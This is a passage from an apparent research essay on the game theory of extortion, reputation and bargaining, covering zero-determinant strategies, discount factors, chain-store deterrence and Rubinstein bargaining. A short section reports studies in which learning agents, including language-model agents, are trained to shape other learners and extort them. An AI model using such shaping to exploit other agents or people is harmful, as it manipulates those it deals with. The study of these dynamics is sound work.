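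δ × (70/117) × 4 > 1, or δ > 117/280, about 0.42.

Longer spells of cooperation do not become worthwhile at any lower δ, so the target's best reply is always to defect if δ is below about 0.42. At w = 0.9, this means the target's own discount factor is below about 0.46. As δ rises above about 0.42, the best reply changes in steps. The averages in this table again weight each round by the chance that play reaches it.

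| Target's effective discount factor | Target's best reply | Target's average | Extortioner's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.42 | always defect | 1 | 1 |
| 0.42 to 0.65 | cooperate and defect in turn | 1.61 | 2.82 |
| 0.65 to 0.71 | cooperate until both have cooperated in the same round, then defect once and start again | 1.78 | 3.33 |
| above 0.71 | always cooperate | 1.91 | 3.73 |

Steady cooperation under grim trigger requires a δ of at least 0.5. In this example, no value of δ lets the target both resist extortion and cooperate with a fair partner. A target with a δ of 0.3 refuses the extortioner but would also cheat a fair partner. A target at 0.45 does worst, because it gives in to the extortioner every other round and still cannot sustain cooperation with a fair partner.

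Other extortioners are easier to resist. Repeating the calculation for any φ, and allowing for the chance that the extortioner goes on cooperating after the target has defected, shows that always defecting is the best reply when

δ ≤ w/(1 + 15φ).

An extortioner who reacts slowly, with a small φ, gives an impatient target little reason to cooperate with it. At χ = 3 and w = 0.9, lowering φ to its smallest workable value, 0.025, raises the limit from 0.42 to 0.65. A target with δ = 0.6 would then refuse the extortioner but could still cooperate with a fair partner. Greed has a similar effect, because a higher χ lowers the largest workable φ. With the fastest possible reactions, the limit rises from 0.29 at χ = 1.5 to 0.53 at χ = 5 and 0.66 at χ = 10.

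An extortioner who knows the target's δ can avoid this problem by using δ instead of w to build the rule. The ratio then holds for payoffs as the target values them, and such a rule exists whenever δ is above 0.5. For a target with δ = 0.6, the mildest option is χ = 6. The extortioner then always cooperates after mutual cooperation, and cooperates with probability two thirds after exploiting the target. The target's best reply is to cooperate always. So with these payoffs, any target patient enough for grim trigger, except one exactly at the threshold, is also open to extortion by someone who has judged its patience correctly.

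When the loss from being exploited once is large compared with the gain from cheating, a target can be patient enough to cooperate but too impatient to give in to extortion. In Rasmusen's version of the game, with payoffs of 8, 7, 0 and −2, the first fraction in Ichinose and Masuda's limit is 0.125 and the second is 2/9, or about 0.22. A target with an effective discount factor of 0.2 can therefore sustain cooperation under grim trigger, but it has no reason to give in to an extortioner, because the initial loss of 2 outweighs even the prospect of mutual cooperation in every later round.

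### Extortion in larger groups

Extortion is more limited in a group than against a single partner. In a public goods game, each player may contribute 1 to a pot, which is multiplied by r and divided equally among all players. Govaert and Cao, in *Zero-Determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer social dilemmas with discounted payoffs*, derive the ratios one player can enforce between its own gain and the others' average gain. With r = 2, their formula allows a ratio of up to 4 in a group of three and about 2.7 in a group of five, and the limit approaches 2 as the group grows. *Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Public Goods Game* also finds that larger groups restrict extortion.

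In a group of five, the upper limit on the ratio an extortioner can enforce is the ratio it would get by free riding. If the other four contribute, a player who never contributes gets 1.6 and the others get 0.6 each, a ratio of about 2.7. Milder ratios require more patience here too. The discount factor must be at least about 0.29 to enforce a ratio of 2, and at least about 0.71 to enforce a ratio of 4/3.

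### Learners that only climb

So far the target has known the extortioner's rule and chosen the best reply to it. A simpler target gradually adjusts its own strategy towards whatever scores higher, without considering that the other player might also change. Press and Dyson call such a target an "evolutionary" player, as opposed to one with a theory of mind about its opponent. This limitation differs from impatience, because a learner may give full weight to payoffs a thousand rounds away and still assume that the other player's strategy is fixed.

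Press and Dyson simulated a learner of this kind against an extortioner with χ = 5. They tried ten ways of weighting the learner's small steps towards a higher score, and in every run it ended at the scores that result when it always cooperates, about 1.59 for itself and 3.94 for the extortioner. They suspected that a path to these scores always exists. Chen and Zinger (2014), in *The Robustness of Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, proved that every path of improvement leads there, provided the learner improves smoothly, doesn't stop while a small change would still help, and doesn't slow towards a standstill. The extortioner doesn't need to know in advance which path the learner will take, or watch it.

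This happens because the fixed ratio makes the two scores rise and fall together. The learner therefore raises its own score exactly when it raises the pair's total, and more cooperation from the learner usually raises that total. This holds under the payoff condition in Chen and Zinger's theorem, that S + T lies between 2P and 2R. Payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 meet the condition, since 5 lies between 2 and 6. *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games* (2021) points out that outside this range a learner may settle on something other than full cooperation. With payoffs of 5, 4, 3 and 0, for example, Press and Dyson's formula for the first uphill step is negative, because one player exploiting the other now produces less in total than mutual defection. A learner that starts by always defecting would find no small change that raises its score, so it would keep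 defecting.

*Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (Miyagawa et al., 2021) extended the theorem to discounted payoffs. Its simulations used discount factors of 0.99 and 0.34 in a game where the threshold for these strategies is one third. The learner moved to full cooperation even at 0.34. Both players share one discount factor, so the extortioner's rule automatically fits how much the learner values future payoffs. The impatient target in the χ = 3 example refused because its δ was well below the w built into the rule. Impatience alone would not have protected it from an extortioner whose rule was built with the target's own δ.

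### Agents that shape other learners

An extortioner in Press and Dyson's sense calculates its strategy from the payoffs. Machine learning researchers have also trained agents to influence how others learn, which they call opponent shaping. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster et al., 2018) presented the early method, LOLA. A LOLA agent updates its strategy by considering how the update will affect the other agent's next learning step. Two LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat and cooperated, while two naive learners, each improving its own score and ignoring the other's learning, ended up defecting. LOLA agents also earned more than naive learners.

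In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (M-FOS), Lu and colleagues (2022) treated each complete episode of the repeated game as one move in a larger game, so that an agent could learn to influence its partner over many rounds of training. Against naive learners, M-FOS learned an extortionate zero-determinant strategy and extracted nearly the maximum possible. When two M-FOS agents trained against each other, they reached mutual cooperation.

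Later work applied shaping to the kind of model that powers today's AI agents. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted M-FOS to language models. Its shaping agents steered other learning models into exploitable outcomes in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and towards better joint results in cooperative games. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), training against varied partners taught sequence models to work out a good response to whichever partner they faced within an episode, without any change to their weights. This ability made them vulnerable to extortion. When both sides could adapt in this way, their pressure on each other led them to cooperate.

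In these results, naive learners lose to shapers because they don't expect their own resistance to change the other side's behaviour, not because they ignore distant payoffs. When a naive learner refuses for a while, it does so by accident and then learns to stop refusing. The 2026 result also suggests that making an agent less adaptive to remove this vulnerability would remove a source of cooperation, because the agents came to cooperate when both sides were vulnerable in this way.

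### Targets that refuse an unfair share

Press and Dyson compare a target that understands the situation to the responder in an ultimatum game, who can only accept the other player's proposed division of money or leave both with nothing. Refusing lowers the target's payoff, but it lowers the extortioner's more. At χ = 3, the extortioner loses 0.3 for each 0.1 the target gives up.

The extortioner's advantage over an ordinary cooperator is also small. It earns more than the 3 per round of mutual cooperation only if the target averages more than 1.67, and the target can average at most 1.91. The target can make extortion less profitable than mutual cooperation by cooperating less, at a loss to itself of about 0.24 per round.

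In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) matched participants with either an extortionate or a generous co-player. The extortioners outscored every one of their human opponents but earned less than the generous co-players did, because people who faced extortion refused to cooperate fully. An agent that cared only about its own payoff and took the extortioner's rule as given would have had no reason to refuse. Hilbe and colleagues attribute the refusals to a concern for fairness.

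In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, a target can punish an extortioner only by lowering both players' payoffs towards those of mutual defection. Roemheld (2013), in *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief*, finds more scope for retaliation in games such as Chicken, where a player who backs down does better than if both escalate. Each player can therefore guarantee itself more than it would get from mutual escalation, and the target can use this to extort the extortioner.

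Refusal works less well when the extortioner has another source of reward or power. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, people played one another for 49 rounds, and in some treatments a player could earn a €10 bonus for being more competitive. Players who behaved like extortioners earned less from the game itself than generous players did in the treatment without a bonus, because their partners often responded by defecting. With the bonus added, extortion was profitable. The partners' resistance also failed to discipline the extortioners, who were no more willing to return cooperation in the last 19 rounds than in the first 30.

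Unequal power had an even clearer effect in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, where one member of each group could replace another. Of the 29 people with this power, 13 behaved as extortioners. They cooperated in 37% of rounds, while the partners they exploited cooperated in 59%. In groups without an extortioner, both sides cooperated in 52%. The extortioners earned 27.1 cents and their partners 16.1 cents, while powerful players who did not extort earned 22.1 cents. Partners had less to gain from fighting over shares when they could lose their place by resisting.

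D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, also found that the success of extortion depends on the game. Their subjects tried to extort one another, but succeeded only in games where extortionate strategies were part of an equilibrium. In other games, the attempts only caused cooperation to break down.

A target's chance of getting better terms by refusing depends largely on whether the extortioner notices. Press and Dyson imagine an extortioner who sets the strategy running and leaves. Holding out against that program lowers the target's payoff in every round and never brings a better offer. An extortioner who stays to watch may lower χ, perhaps as far as the fair value of 1.

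## Refusing to pay in order to deter later demands

A refusal can also deter threateners who have not yet made a demand. If they see that a target would rather suffer the harm than pay, they may decide that threatening it is a waste of effort. The target loses more today than if it had paid, but if its refusal deters later threateners, it saves the payments they would have demanded.

### The price of a refusal

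Suppose a new threatener appears in every round, demands 10, and does a harm of 40 at once if the target refuses. Each has arranged for the harm to follow automatically, so the threat is credible, and each knows how the target answered earlier demands. Paying every time costs the target 10/(1 − δ). If a single refusal keeps all later threateners away, refusing costs 40 once. It is the better choice if

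40 < 10/(1 − δ), or δ > 0.75.

Refusing is the better choice when the agent's discount factor, δ, exceeds 1 minus the ratio of the demand to the harm. Larger demands are therefore easier to resist. If the threatened harm is 40, a demand of 30 lowers the threshold to 0.25, while a demand of 1 raises it to 0.975.

This is the most favourable case for the target. Some threateners may make demands even when they expect a refusal. If a share f of them do, a target that always refuses loses 40 now and an average of 40f in each later round, so refusing is better than paying only if δ exceeds 0.75/(1 − f). If one threatener in ten behaves this way, the threshold is 0.83. If one in four or more do, refusing is not worthwhile however patient the target is. *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) gives an equivalent condition for a firm that fights new competitors to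 deter others. Threateners may also need more than one refusal to be convinced. If they need three in a row, δ must exceed 0.91.

A threatener can make the same kind of investment. Suppose it must spend 30 to carry out a threat, and that doing so once persuades its targets to pay 10 in every later round. Carrying out the threat is worthwhile if

30 < 10δ/(1 − δ), or δ > 0.75.

The thresholds match because both sides face the same trade-off. By refusing, the target loses 30 more today than it would by paying, but it saves 10 in every later round. Shavell and Spier's threatener makes only one threat, to one target, so it has no such later income.

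### Why a refusal may convince nobody

The economist Reinhard Selten's chain-store paradox is a puzzle about such investments. A chain store has branches in several towns, and in each town in turn a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If one opens, the store can share the market or start a price war that hurts both. Intuitively, the store should fight the first few rivals to frighten off the rest. A target of extortion is in the same position. A demand is like a new shop, paying is like sharing the market, and refusing is like starting a price war.

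Now suppose everybody knows that there are twenty threateners. When the target faces the last one, it has no later threats to deter, so it pays even if it refused the first nineteen. The last threatener expects this, so refusing the nineteenth wouldn't deter it, and the target pays the nineteenth too. The same backward reasoning, which also rules out cooperation before a known last round, applies to each earlier threatener, so the target pays all twenty.

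This problem disappears if the series of threateners is endless, but there are then many equilibria. Milgrom and Roberts show that in one of them, as long as the target has never paid, it refuses every demand and threateners leave it alone. A single payment would bring demands for ever. With the numbers above, this equilibrium requires a δ of at least 0.75. Always paying is also an equilibrium, and there are countless others, including some in which a patient target pays at regular intervals and refuses in between. Dekel and Farrell (1990), in *One-Sided Patience with One-Sided Communication Does Not Justify Stackelberg Equilibrium*, argue that patience alone gives no reason to expect the patient player's favourite outcome. If that player could choose the equilibrium at the start, it could presumably change its choice later.

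### A small doubt about the target

A refusal gives threateners information when they are slightly unsure what kind of target they face. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) added to the finite chain-store game a small chance that the store is a "strong" type that prefers to fight. An ordinary store can then gain by imitating the strong one.

Suppose a target has a one-in-ten chance of being a type that always refuses, and each threatener loses as much from a refusal as it gains from a payment. A threatener then makes a demand only if it thinks a refusal is less likely than a payment. In Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium, nobody makes a demand until three threateners are left. With five or more left, even an ordinary target would always refuse a demand, because paying would show that it is ordinary and invite demands from every later threatener. With four left,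 an ordinary target would refuse with probability of about 0.78, which is still enough to deter the fourth-last threatener.

The third-last threatener does make a demand. An ordinary target refuses with probability 1/3, so the overall chance of a refusal is 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.4. After a refusal, the chance that the target is stubborn rises to 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The next threatener is then indifferent between making a demand and leaving the target alone. If it makes a demand and the target refuses again, the chance that the target is stubborn rises to 0.5. An ordinary target always pays the last threatener.

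Even a one-in-a-thousand chance that the target is the stubborn type deters threateners as long as more than ten of them are still to come. These figures assume no discounting and a harm less than twice the payment. Kreps and Wilson find that greater harm complicates the last few rounds, but threateners still leave the target alone when enough of them are still to come.

An ordinary store gives in to the first challenge if it is too impatient, meaning that its discount factor is below a threshold. By Kreps and Wilson's formula, the threshold is 0.75 for a demand of 10 and a harm of 40, the same as in the simple calculation. Above this threshold, the store can still keep challengers away if the series is long enough.

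Milgrom and Roberts reach similar conclusions by assuming a different kind of doubt, in which rivals suspect that the firm may be following a fixed rule, perhaps because it has bound itself in advance. A more patient firm is readier to fight, which discourages rivals and so makes a reputation for fighting more valuable. More frequent challenges have the same effect, so an agent that receives demands every day has more reason to refuse them than one that receives a demand every year.

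Kreps and Wilson point out that refusing can deter even threateners who know that the target is the ordinary type, as long as they are unsure whether the other threateners know it too. The target may then refuse in order to impress the others.

### What a patient target can count on

Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, studied a long-run player who meets a series of opponents, each of whom plays once. Suppose the opponents give some positive probability, however small, to the player always using the strategy it would most like to commit to. Then, as the player's discount factor approaches 1, its lowest possible payoff in any Nash equilibrium approaches what it would get from that commitment. For a target of extortion, the best commitment is to always refuse, which gives it the payoff of facing no demands.

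*Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013) explains that refusing to pay can deter later demands because opponents can be surprised only a limited number of times. Suppose a threatener gains 10 if the target pays and loses 30 if it refuses. It makes a demand only if it thinks the chance of a refusal is at most one quarter. If the target then refuses, the perceived chance that it is a stubborn type, which always refuses, at least quadruples. Starting from one in a thousand, four refusals raise that chance to at least 0.256, which is above one quarter, so no threatener makes a fifth demand.

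Milgrom and Roberts calculate the same limits in a numerical example. The table adds what these limits imply for a target that loses 40 each time it refuses, assuming the worst case, in which all the demands come at the start.

| Initial chance of the stubborn type | Most demands the target has to refuse | δ above which refusing is sure to beat always paying | Greatest average loss per round at δ = 0.99 |
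|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 0.93 | 1.6 |
| 1 in 1 million | 9 | 0.97 | 3.5 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 14 | 0.98 | 5.3 |

A target that always pays loses 10 per round, so a very patient target loses much less by refusing, even if threateners think it is extremely unlikely to be stubborn. But this argument gives no useful guarantee to a target with a δ of 0.8, which would refuse if one refusal were enough to deter later demands.

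Levine and Fudenberg add that the result needs modifying when the players move one after the other, because opponents may not see enough to tell one strategy from another. This matters less for a target that wants a reputation for refusing, since every demand lets it show that it will refuse, and if no demand comes, it already has what it wants. But a player that wants a reputation for honesty may be unable to build one, because it can't demonstrate honesty to partners who never trust it.

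### When the threatener is there to stay

A threatener who keeps coming back may want a reputation too. Kreps and Wilson also study a single rival who challenges the store repeatedly and may itself be a type that never gives in. The result resembles a game of chicken. Each side, if it is not that type, holds out at a loss in the hope that the other will give in first, and each round of fighting makes both look more stubborn. This requires both sides to expect later rounds, since a rival who plays only once has little reason to pretend to be tough.

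The stakes are balanced between the threatener who spends 30 to gain 10 a round and the target who suffers 40 to save 10. In the continuous-time version of Kreps and Wilson's model, the side with the stronger reputation for stubbornness then has the advantage. The other side, if it is not actually stubborn, can expect no more than it would get by giving in immediately.

Celentani, Fudenberg and colleagues (1996), in *Maintaining a Reputation Against a Long-Lived Opponent*, consider two long-lived players with different discount factors, where the less patient one is unsure what type the other is. They find that the more patient player can secure roughly what it would get by publicly committing to a strategy for the whole repeated game. If the less patient player is still fairly patient, this is almost the most the more patient player can get while leaving the other at least the payoff it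 could guarantee itself.

Their example is a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 1, mutual defection gives each 0, and a player who defects on a cooperator gets 2 while the cooperator loses 1. The more patient player can average close to 1.5 per round, compared with 1 from mutual cooperation, for example by alternating between cooperating and defecting while the other player always cooperates. The less patient player then averages about 0, no better than under permanent mutual defection. A threatener who is more patient than its target can therefore take nearly all the gains from the relationship, while a more patient target can keep the threatener from getting them.

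A completely myopic partner would avoid this exploitation, since no promise of later cooperation could persuade it to cooperate now, but both players would then earn 0. The patient player profits most from a partner patient enough to respond to rewards and punishments, but less patient than itself.

The result depends on the patient player seeing the other's actions imperfectly. Occasional errors eventually trigger every reward and punishment, so the less patient player learns how the patient player would respond to actions it never meant to take. Without errors, it may hold mistaken beliefs about those responses indefinitely. For this case, Celentani and colleagues cite earlier work by Schmidt, which found a guarantee only for strategies that hold the opponent to the lowest payoff it can be forced to accept. That guarantee is not useful in the prisoner's dilemma, but it is more useful to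 a target of extortion, because a threatener who is always refused can do no better than not threatening.

Reputation may help a player less against several long-lived opponents than against one. *Competition, Reputation, and Market Power* reports that several such opponents can severely limit what even a very patient dominant player gains from reputation.

### The same patience for threats and promises

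Kreps (2018), in *Screening for Mr. Good Bob*, compares a threat with a promise. In both games, a partner decides each round whether to deal with a player, who can then treat the partner well or badly. After any bad treatment, the partner never deals with the player again.

In the threat game, the player wants to be left alone. It gets 0 if the partner stays away, loses 1 if it treats the partner well, and loses more than 1 if it treats the partner badly. A target that wants no more demands is in this position, where paying counts as treating the partner well and refusing counts as treating it badly. In the promise game, the player wants to be trusted. It gets 0 if the partner stays away, 1 if it treats the partner well, and more than 1 if it cheats.

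The player carries out its threat if the loss from doing so is less than 1/(1 − δ), and it keeps its promise if the gain from cheating is below the same limit. At δ = 0.75 the limit is 4, so the player will accept a loss of up to 4 to save 1 a round, and will forgo a gain of up to 4 to keep earning 1 a round. At δ = 0.5 the limit falls to 2. An agent made less patient so that it will resist extortion may therefore lose its willingness both to refuse demands and to keep promises.

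Kreps is mainly interested in how the partner can detect a player who only wants to cheat once. One method is to start with small stakes and raise them gradually. An impatient cheat reveals itself earlier than a patient one, which behaves well until the stakes are large. Suppose a cheat gains 4 by cheating and loses 1 by behaving well, and both amounts rise in proportion to the stakes. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, it waits if the stakes will grow by more than about 39% before the next round. At δ = 0.5, it waits only if they will grow by more than 150%. Partners can therefore build trust faster if the cheats they fear are impatient.

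### False reports as a threat

Reputation requires later players to learn what happened earlier, often from reports by the people involved. In *The Use and Misuse of Coordinated Punishments*, Barron and Guo (2019) show how people can use such reports for extortion. In their model, a long-lived employer meets a series of workers, each for one round. Each worker chooses how hard to work, the employer chooses what to pay, and the worker then sends a message that all later workers see. Only the employer and that worker see the work and the payment.

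Since each worker leaves after one round, the employer pays only to avoid a bad report. But a worker who has done nothing can also threaten to tell the other workers that the employer cheated unless it pays. Any threat strong enough to make the employer pay for hard work would also make it pay for no work. Workers therefore have no reason to work, and Barron and Guo prove that nobody does in any equilibrium, however patient the employer is.

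Refusing to pay doesn't earn the employer a reputation for resisting extortion here, because later workers see only the report and can't tell an employer who refused a shirker from one who cheated an honest worker. A myopic employer would ignore the threat of a bad report, but it would also never pay anyone, so nobody would work for it.

The result assumes that workers can commit to sending particular messages in response to particular payments. Barron and Guo also show that, without this commitment, there are equilibria in which workers are willing to carry out such threats. They also cite real cases, such as eBay's early days, when sellers obtained good reviews by threatening to leave bad reviews of any buyer who complained. Sellers put in less effort as a result, and buyers were less satisfied.

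Barron and Guo examine several remedies:

- **Public evidence of the work:** Perfect evidence removes the problem, because only workers who made an effort can trigger a punishment. With unreliable evidence, workers can still extort something, and they exert less effort in equilibrium. Workers themselves prefer somewhat unreliable investigations, since these leave them more to gain.
- **Public evidence of payments:** This can make the employer willing to pay those who work and refuse those who don't. However, it works only if the employer is exactly indifferent between paying and not paying, and others sometimes punish an employer who did nothing wrong.
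- **Continuing relationships:** If the employer and worker will deal with each other again, they can punish shirking and non-payment directly. Their later dealings can also reward the employer for refusing extortion. Weak relationships offer too little reward to make lucrative threats unattractive.

### Does impatience protect the target?

In the earlier example, a threatener demands 10 and threatens an immediate harm of 40. A target with δ below 0.75 has no reason to build a reputation for refusing. Since even a myopic target would rather lose 10 than 40, it gives in to every credible threat of this kind.

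An impatient target may still avoid paying if the threatener is impatient too. If carrying out the threat costs 30 and the threatener's δ, like the target's, is below 0.75, later payments can't justify that cost. A target that knows this can refuse safely, whatever its own patience. If only the target is impatient, it pays. If both are patient, both have reason to hold out, and the target may suffer the harm several times before either gives in. A threatener who can profit by selling a secret to a newspaper has reason to carry out the threat however impatient they are.

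Impatience protects a target more when the threatened harm is delayed, because the target gives later harm less weight. But a very patient target may also refuse to pay, to avoid later demands. The targets most likely to pay are therefore again those of intermediate patience.

People sometimes carry out a costly threat even when they have nothing to gain from it later. In *Credible Threats*, Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025) study a game in which one player can share money or grab most of it, and the other can then accept the smaller amount or destroy both players' payoffs. In one version, the second player gets 3 by accepting and nothing by punishing, so a player who cared only about money would accept. When the experimenters let the second player send a message first, threats made costly punishment more common and deterred the first player from grabbing. Dufwenberg and colleagues attribute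 the extra punishment to anger, because someone who has made a threat expects it to work and is more frustrated when it doesn't.

A developer could likewise program an AI agent to carry out every threat, even when doing so leaves the agent worse off. A developer could also program a target to refuse every demand, so the stubborn type in these models could actually exist. Such a target would not need to be patient, but threateners would have to believe that it had been programmed this way.

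## Bargaining over shares when both sides can wait

Before two agents can keep a bargain, they have to agree on its terms. The repeated prisoner's dilemma omits this step, because its payoffs already fix what each player gets from mutual cooperation. When the terms are negotiable, an agent that loses a lot by waiting tends to end up with a smaller share, even if nobody has threatened it.

### Taking turns to make offers

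The economist Ariel Rubinstein published the standard model of such bargaining in 1982. Two players divide a cake of size 1. Player 1 proposes a division, and player 2 accepts or refuses. After a refusal, one round passes and player 2 makes the next proposal. They take turns proposing until one of them accepts the other's proposal. Each player discounts a delayed share at its own δ, and players who never agree get nothing.

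A player might threaten to refuse anything less than 70%. *Binding Agreements I* (Ray, 2006) explains why this threat is not credible. A player with a δ of 0.9 that expects 70% in the next round should accept anything above 63% now. Ruling out such threats leaves only one possible division.

To find it, let x be the share that player 1 keeps when it proposes, and y the share that player 2 keeps when it proposes. If player 2 refuses, it gets y one round later, which is worth δ₂y now. Player 1 therefore offers exactly δ₂y and keeps the rest:

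x = 1 − δ₂y.

By the same reasoning, y = 1 − δ₁x. Substituting this into the first equation gives x = 1 − δ₂ + δ₁δ₂x, so

x = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂).

Player 2 accepts immediately. The table shows an agent's share when its partner's discount factor is 0.95.

| Agent's discount factor | Share if the agent makes the first offer | Share if the partner does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 5% |
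| 0.8 | 21% | 17% |
| 0.95 | 51% | 49% |
| 0.99 | 84% | 83% |

Two players who both have a δ of 0.95 split the cake about 51 to 49, with the slightly larger share going to whoever moves first. An agent with a δ of 0.8 gets only about a fifth against a player at 0.95. That agent is patient enough to sustain cooperation in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where grim trigger requires a δ of 0.5, but it isn't patient enough to get a fair share here.

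Shorter bargaining rounds can make an impatient agent a more reliable partner, because they bring both players' discount factors closer to 1. But the ratio between the players' discount rates stays the same, so the agent doesn't get a better deal. If those rates are r₁ and r₂, player 1's share approaches r₂/(r₁ + r₂) as the rounds shrink. For the agent with a discount factor of 0.8, that limit is 19%.

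A risk that the talks will collapse helps the impatient agent, because it makes waiting worse for both sides. If each refusal carries a one-in-ten chance that the opportunity disappears, the effective discount factor falls from 0.8 to 0.72 for the impatient agent and from 0.95 to 0.855 for the patient one. The impatient agent's share as first mover then rises from 21% to 38%.

### How far the result depends on the rules

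Patience matters in Rubinstein's model because both sides can make offers. *Modeling Bargaining* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2005) shows that if only one player can propose, that player takes everything, even if it is very impatient and the other is not. The other player gains nothing by refusing, because the next offer will be no better. If there is a known last round and no discounting, whoever proposes in that round takes everything. A marketplace rule that lets only sellers' agents name a price could therefore matter more than either side's discount factor.

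Having another deal available may not help a player either. In an exercise by Osborne and Rubinstein, each player can walk away at the end of a round. This option does not change the outcome if walking away is worth less to each player than that player's share in the original game.

With three or more players, there is no longer a single predicted outcome. Ray describes a version in which the first player to refuse makes the next proposal. With three players and a δ above 0.5, one equilibrium gives the whole cake to the first proposer, because the others expect that anyone who refuses will get nothing. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, find that even two players can have several equilibria if their payoffs until they agree depend on a game they play with each other. Two agents that can help or hurt each other while they negotiate are in this position.

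People also care about more than their share and the delay. Osborne and Rubinstein report that many experiments with a single take-it-or-leave-it offer end near an equal split or a two-thirds to one-third split, although in theory the proposer gets everything. They suggest that some proposers want to be fair and some responders would rather get nothing than accept an insulting offer. An impatient agent may therefore do better against people than the table implies.

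### Why a long future can delay agreement

In Rubinstein's model the players carry out the agreed division immediately, so neither can cheat. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, studies two states that must first choose between two deals and then keep the chosen one in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each state prefers a different deal, but both prefer either deal to none. In the first phase, each holds out for its preferred deal until one gives in, and the delay hurts both.

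The second phase follows the earlier grim-trigger calculation. A round lasts as long as it takes to detect cheating, so faster detection has the same effect as more patience. Unequal deals again need more patience than equal ones. If the states are so impatient that only one of the two deals would hold, they have no choice of deals to bargain over. If neither would hold, they have no reason to negotiate seriously.

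When either deal would last, a long future makes the better one worth waiting for. In one of Fearon's examples, a state gets 1 a year from its preferred deal, 0 from the other, and loses 5 a year while there is no agreement. If the states discount at 10% a year, getting the better deal forever is worth 10 more than getting the worse one. Holding out a little longer is worthwhile only if the other side is likely enough to give in, and the expected gain equals the loss when it gives in at a rate of 0.5 a year. Since either side may give in at that rate, the average wait is one year.

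At a discount rate of 1%, the better deal is worth 100 more. The balancing rate falls to 0.05 a year, and the average wait rises to ten years. At a discount rate of 50%, the average wait is about ten weeks. These figures describe the slowest equilibrium. In others, one side may give in immediately, which shortens the average wait.

The longer wait isn't necessarily worse for the states. In the slowest equilibrium, each expects to do exactly as well as if it had conceded at the start, whatever the discount rate. Patient states wait longer, but they mind waiting less. The delay is a bigger problem for anyone who needs the agreement sooner than the negotiators do, such as a company whose very patient agents are holding out for better terms.

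Fearon's result depends on only two deals being possible. If the states could divide the gains in any proportion and knew each other's payoffs, they would normally agree immediately at any discount rate, as in Rubinstein's model. Two purchasing agents haggling over a price can settle on a figure in between, but two agents choosing between incompatible data formats have no middle option unless one can pay the other to give way.

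Private information can bring the delay back. In another version of Fearon's model, each side knows only its own loss from going without an agreement, which is between 1 and 2 a year, and the better deal is again worth 1 a year more. At a discount rate of 10%, a side that loses 1.2 a year will hold out for about 11 years, and a side that loses 1.8 for only about 14 months. Holding out shows that a side can bear the wait, and the less harm waiting does, the longer the side must hold out to show this. Fearon acknowledges that the theoretical results are unclear when many deals are possible and information is private. In some models agreement becomes immediate as the losses from delay shrink, while in others the wait grows without limit.

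Fearon's historical evidence fits the argument but doesn't isolate the effect of patience. In 1955, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not sustain the arms race indefinitely and that the United States should not give up its bargaining power for little in return. Fearon reads this as a decision to hold out. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, the key concessions came only in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority expired. Governments often settle short-lived matters quickly, such as joint intervention in currency markets, whereas border disputes can last for decades. But Fearon notes that discount rates are hard to measure and that complexity and domestic politics also delay agreements. Studies of serious negotiations may also understate the problem of cheating, because states rarely negotiate seriously over deals they don't expect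 to hold.

Bargaining can end sooner when more parties are involved, because a state that holds out for better terms risks being left out of a deal among the others. Fearon points out that this risk works much like a higher discount rate.

### When today's strength decides tomorrow's share

Patience can also encourage agents to invest in fighting over the gains. *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 1996) models a conflict in which agents waste more when they value the future more. They also waste more when they start with more resources, when those resources can grow faster, and when conflict is more effective. An agent that arms now can claim more later, so arming is worth more to an agent that cares more about later rounds.

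The mechanism is easier to see in a simpler contest, where two agents arm once and then divide 10 in every later round in proportion to what each spent. The whole stream is worth 10δ/(1 − δ), and in equilibrium each agent spends a quarter of that. Myopic agents (δ = 0) therefore spend nothing, while each agent spends 2.5 at δ = 0.5 and 22.5 at δ = 0.9. They still divide the stream equally, so all the spending is wasted.

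McBride and Skaperdas (2009) take the argument further, from arming to open conflict. Imagine that two equally strong agents can share 10 in each round, but each must spend 2 a round on arms to keep the other from taking everything. Settling gives each of them 3 a round. If they fight once, they destroy 4 of that round's 10, and the winner takes the remaining 6 and everything in later rounds, with no further need for arms. Before the fight, each expects 1 in the current round and an average of 5 in each later round. Fighting therefore costs each agent 2 now and gains it an average of 2 in every later round, which is worthwhile if

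2δ/(1 − δ) > 2, or δ > 0.5.

In this made-up example, making the agents more patient leads them to fight instead of settle. McBride and Skaperdas tested their model in the laboratory and found that people chose risky conflict more often as the future became more important. By contrast, Dal Bó's experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma found that people cooperated more often as the future became more important.

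The difference depends largely on whether the loser can still retaliate. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who has been cheated can defect at full strength in the next round. Grim trigger could deter arming in the same way if both sides kept that ability. But a fight that permanently removes one side leaves nobody to punish the winner. Fearon similarly argues that conditional retaliation may fail when today's outcome changes who has the power to retaliate tomorrow.

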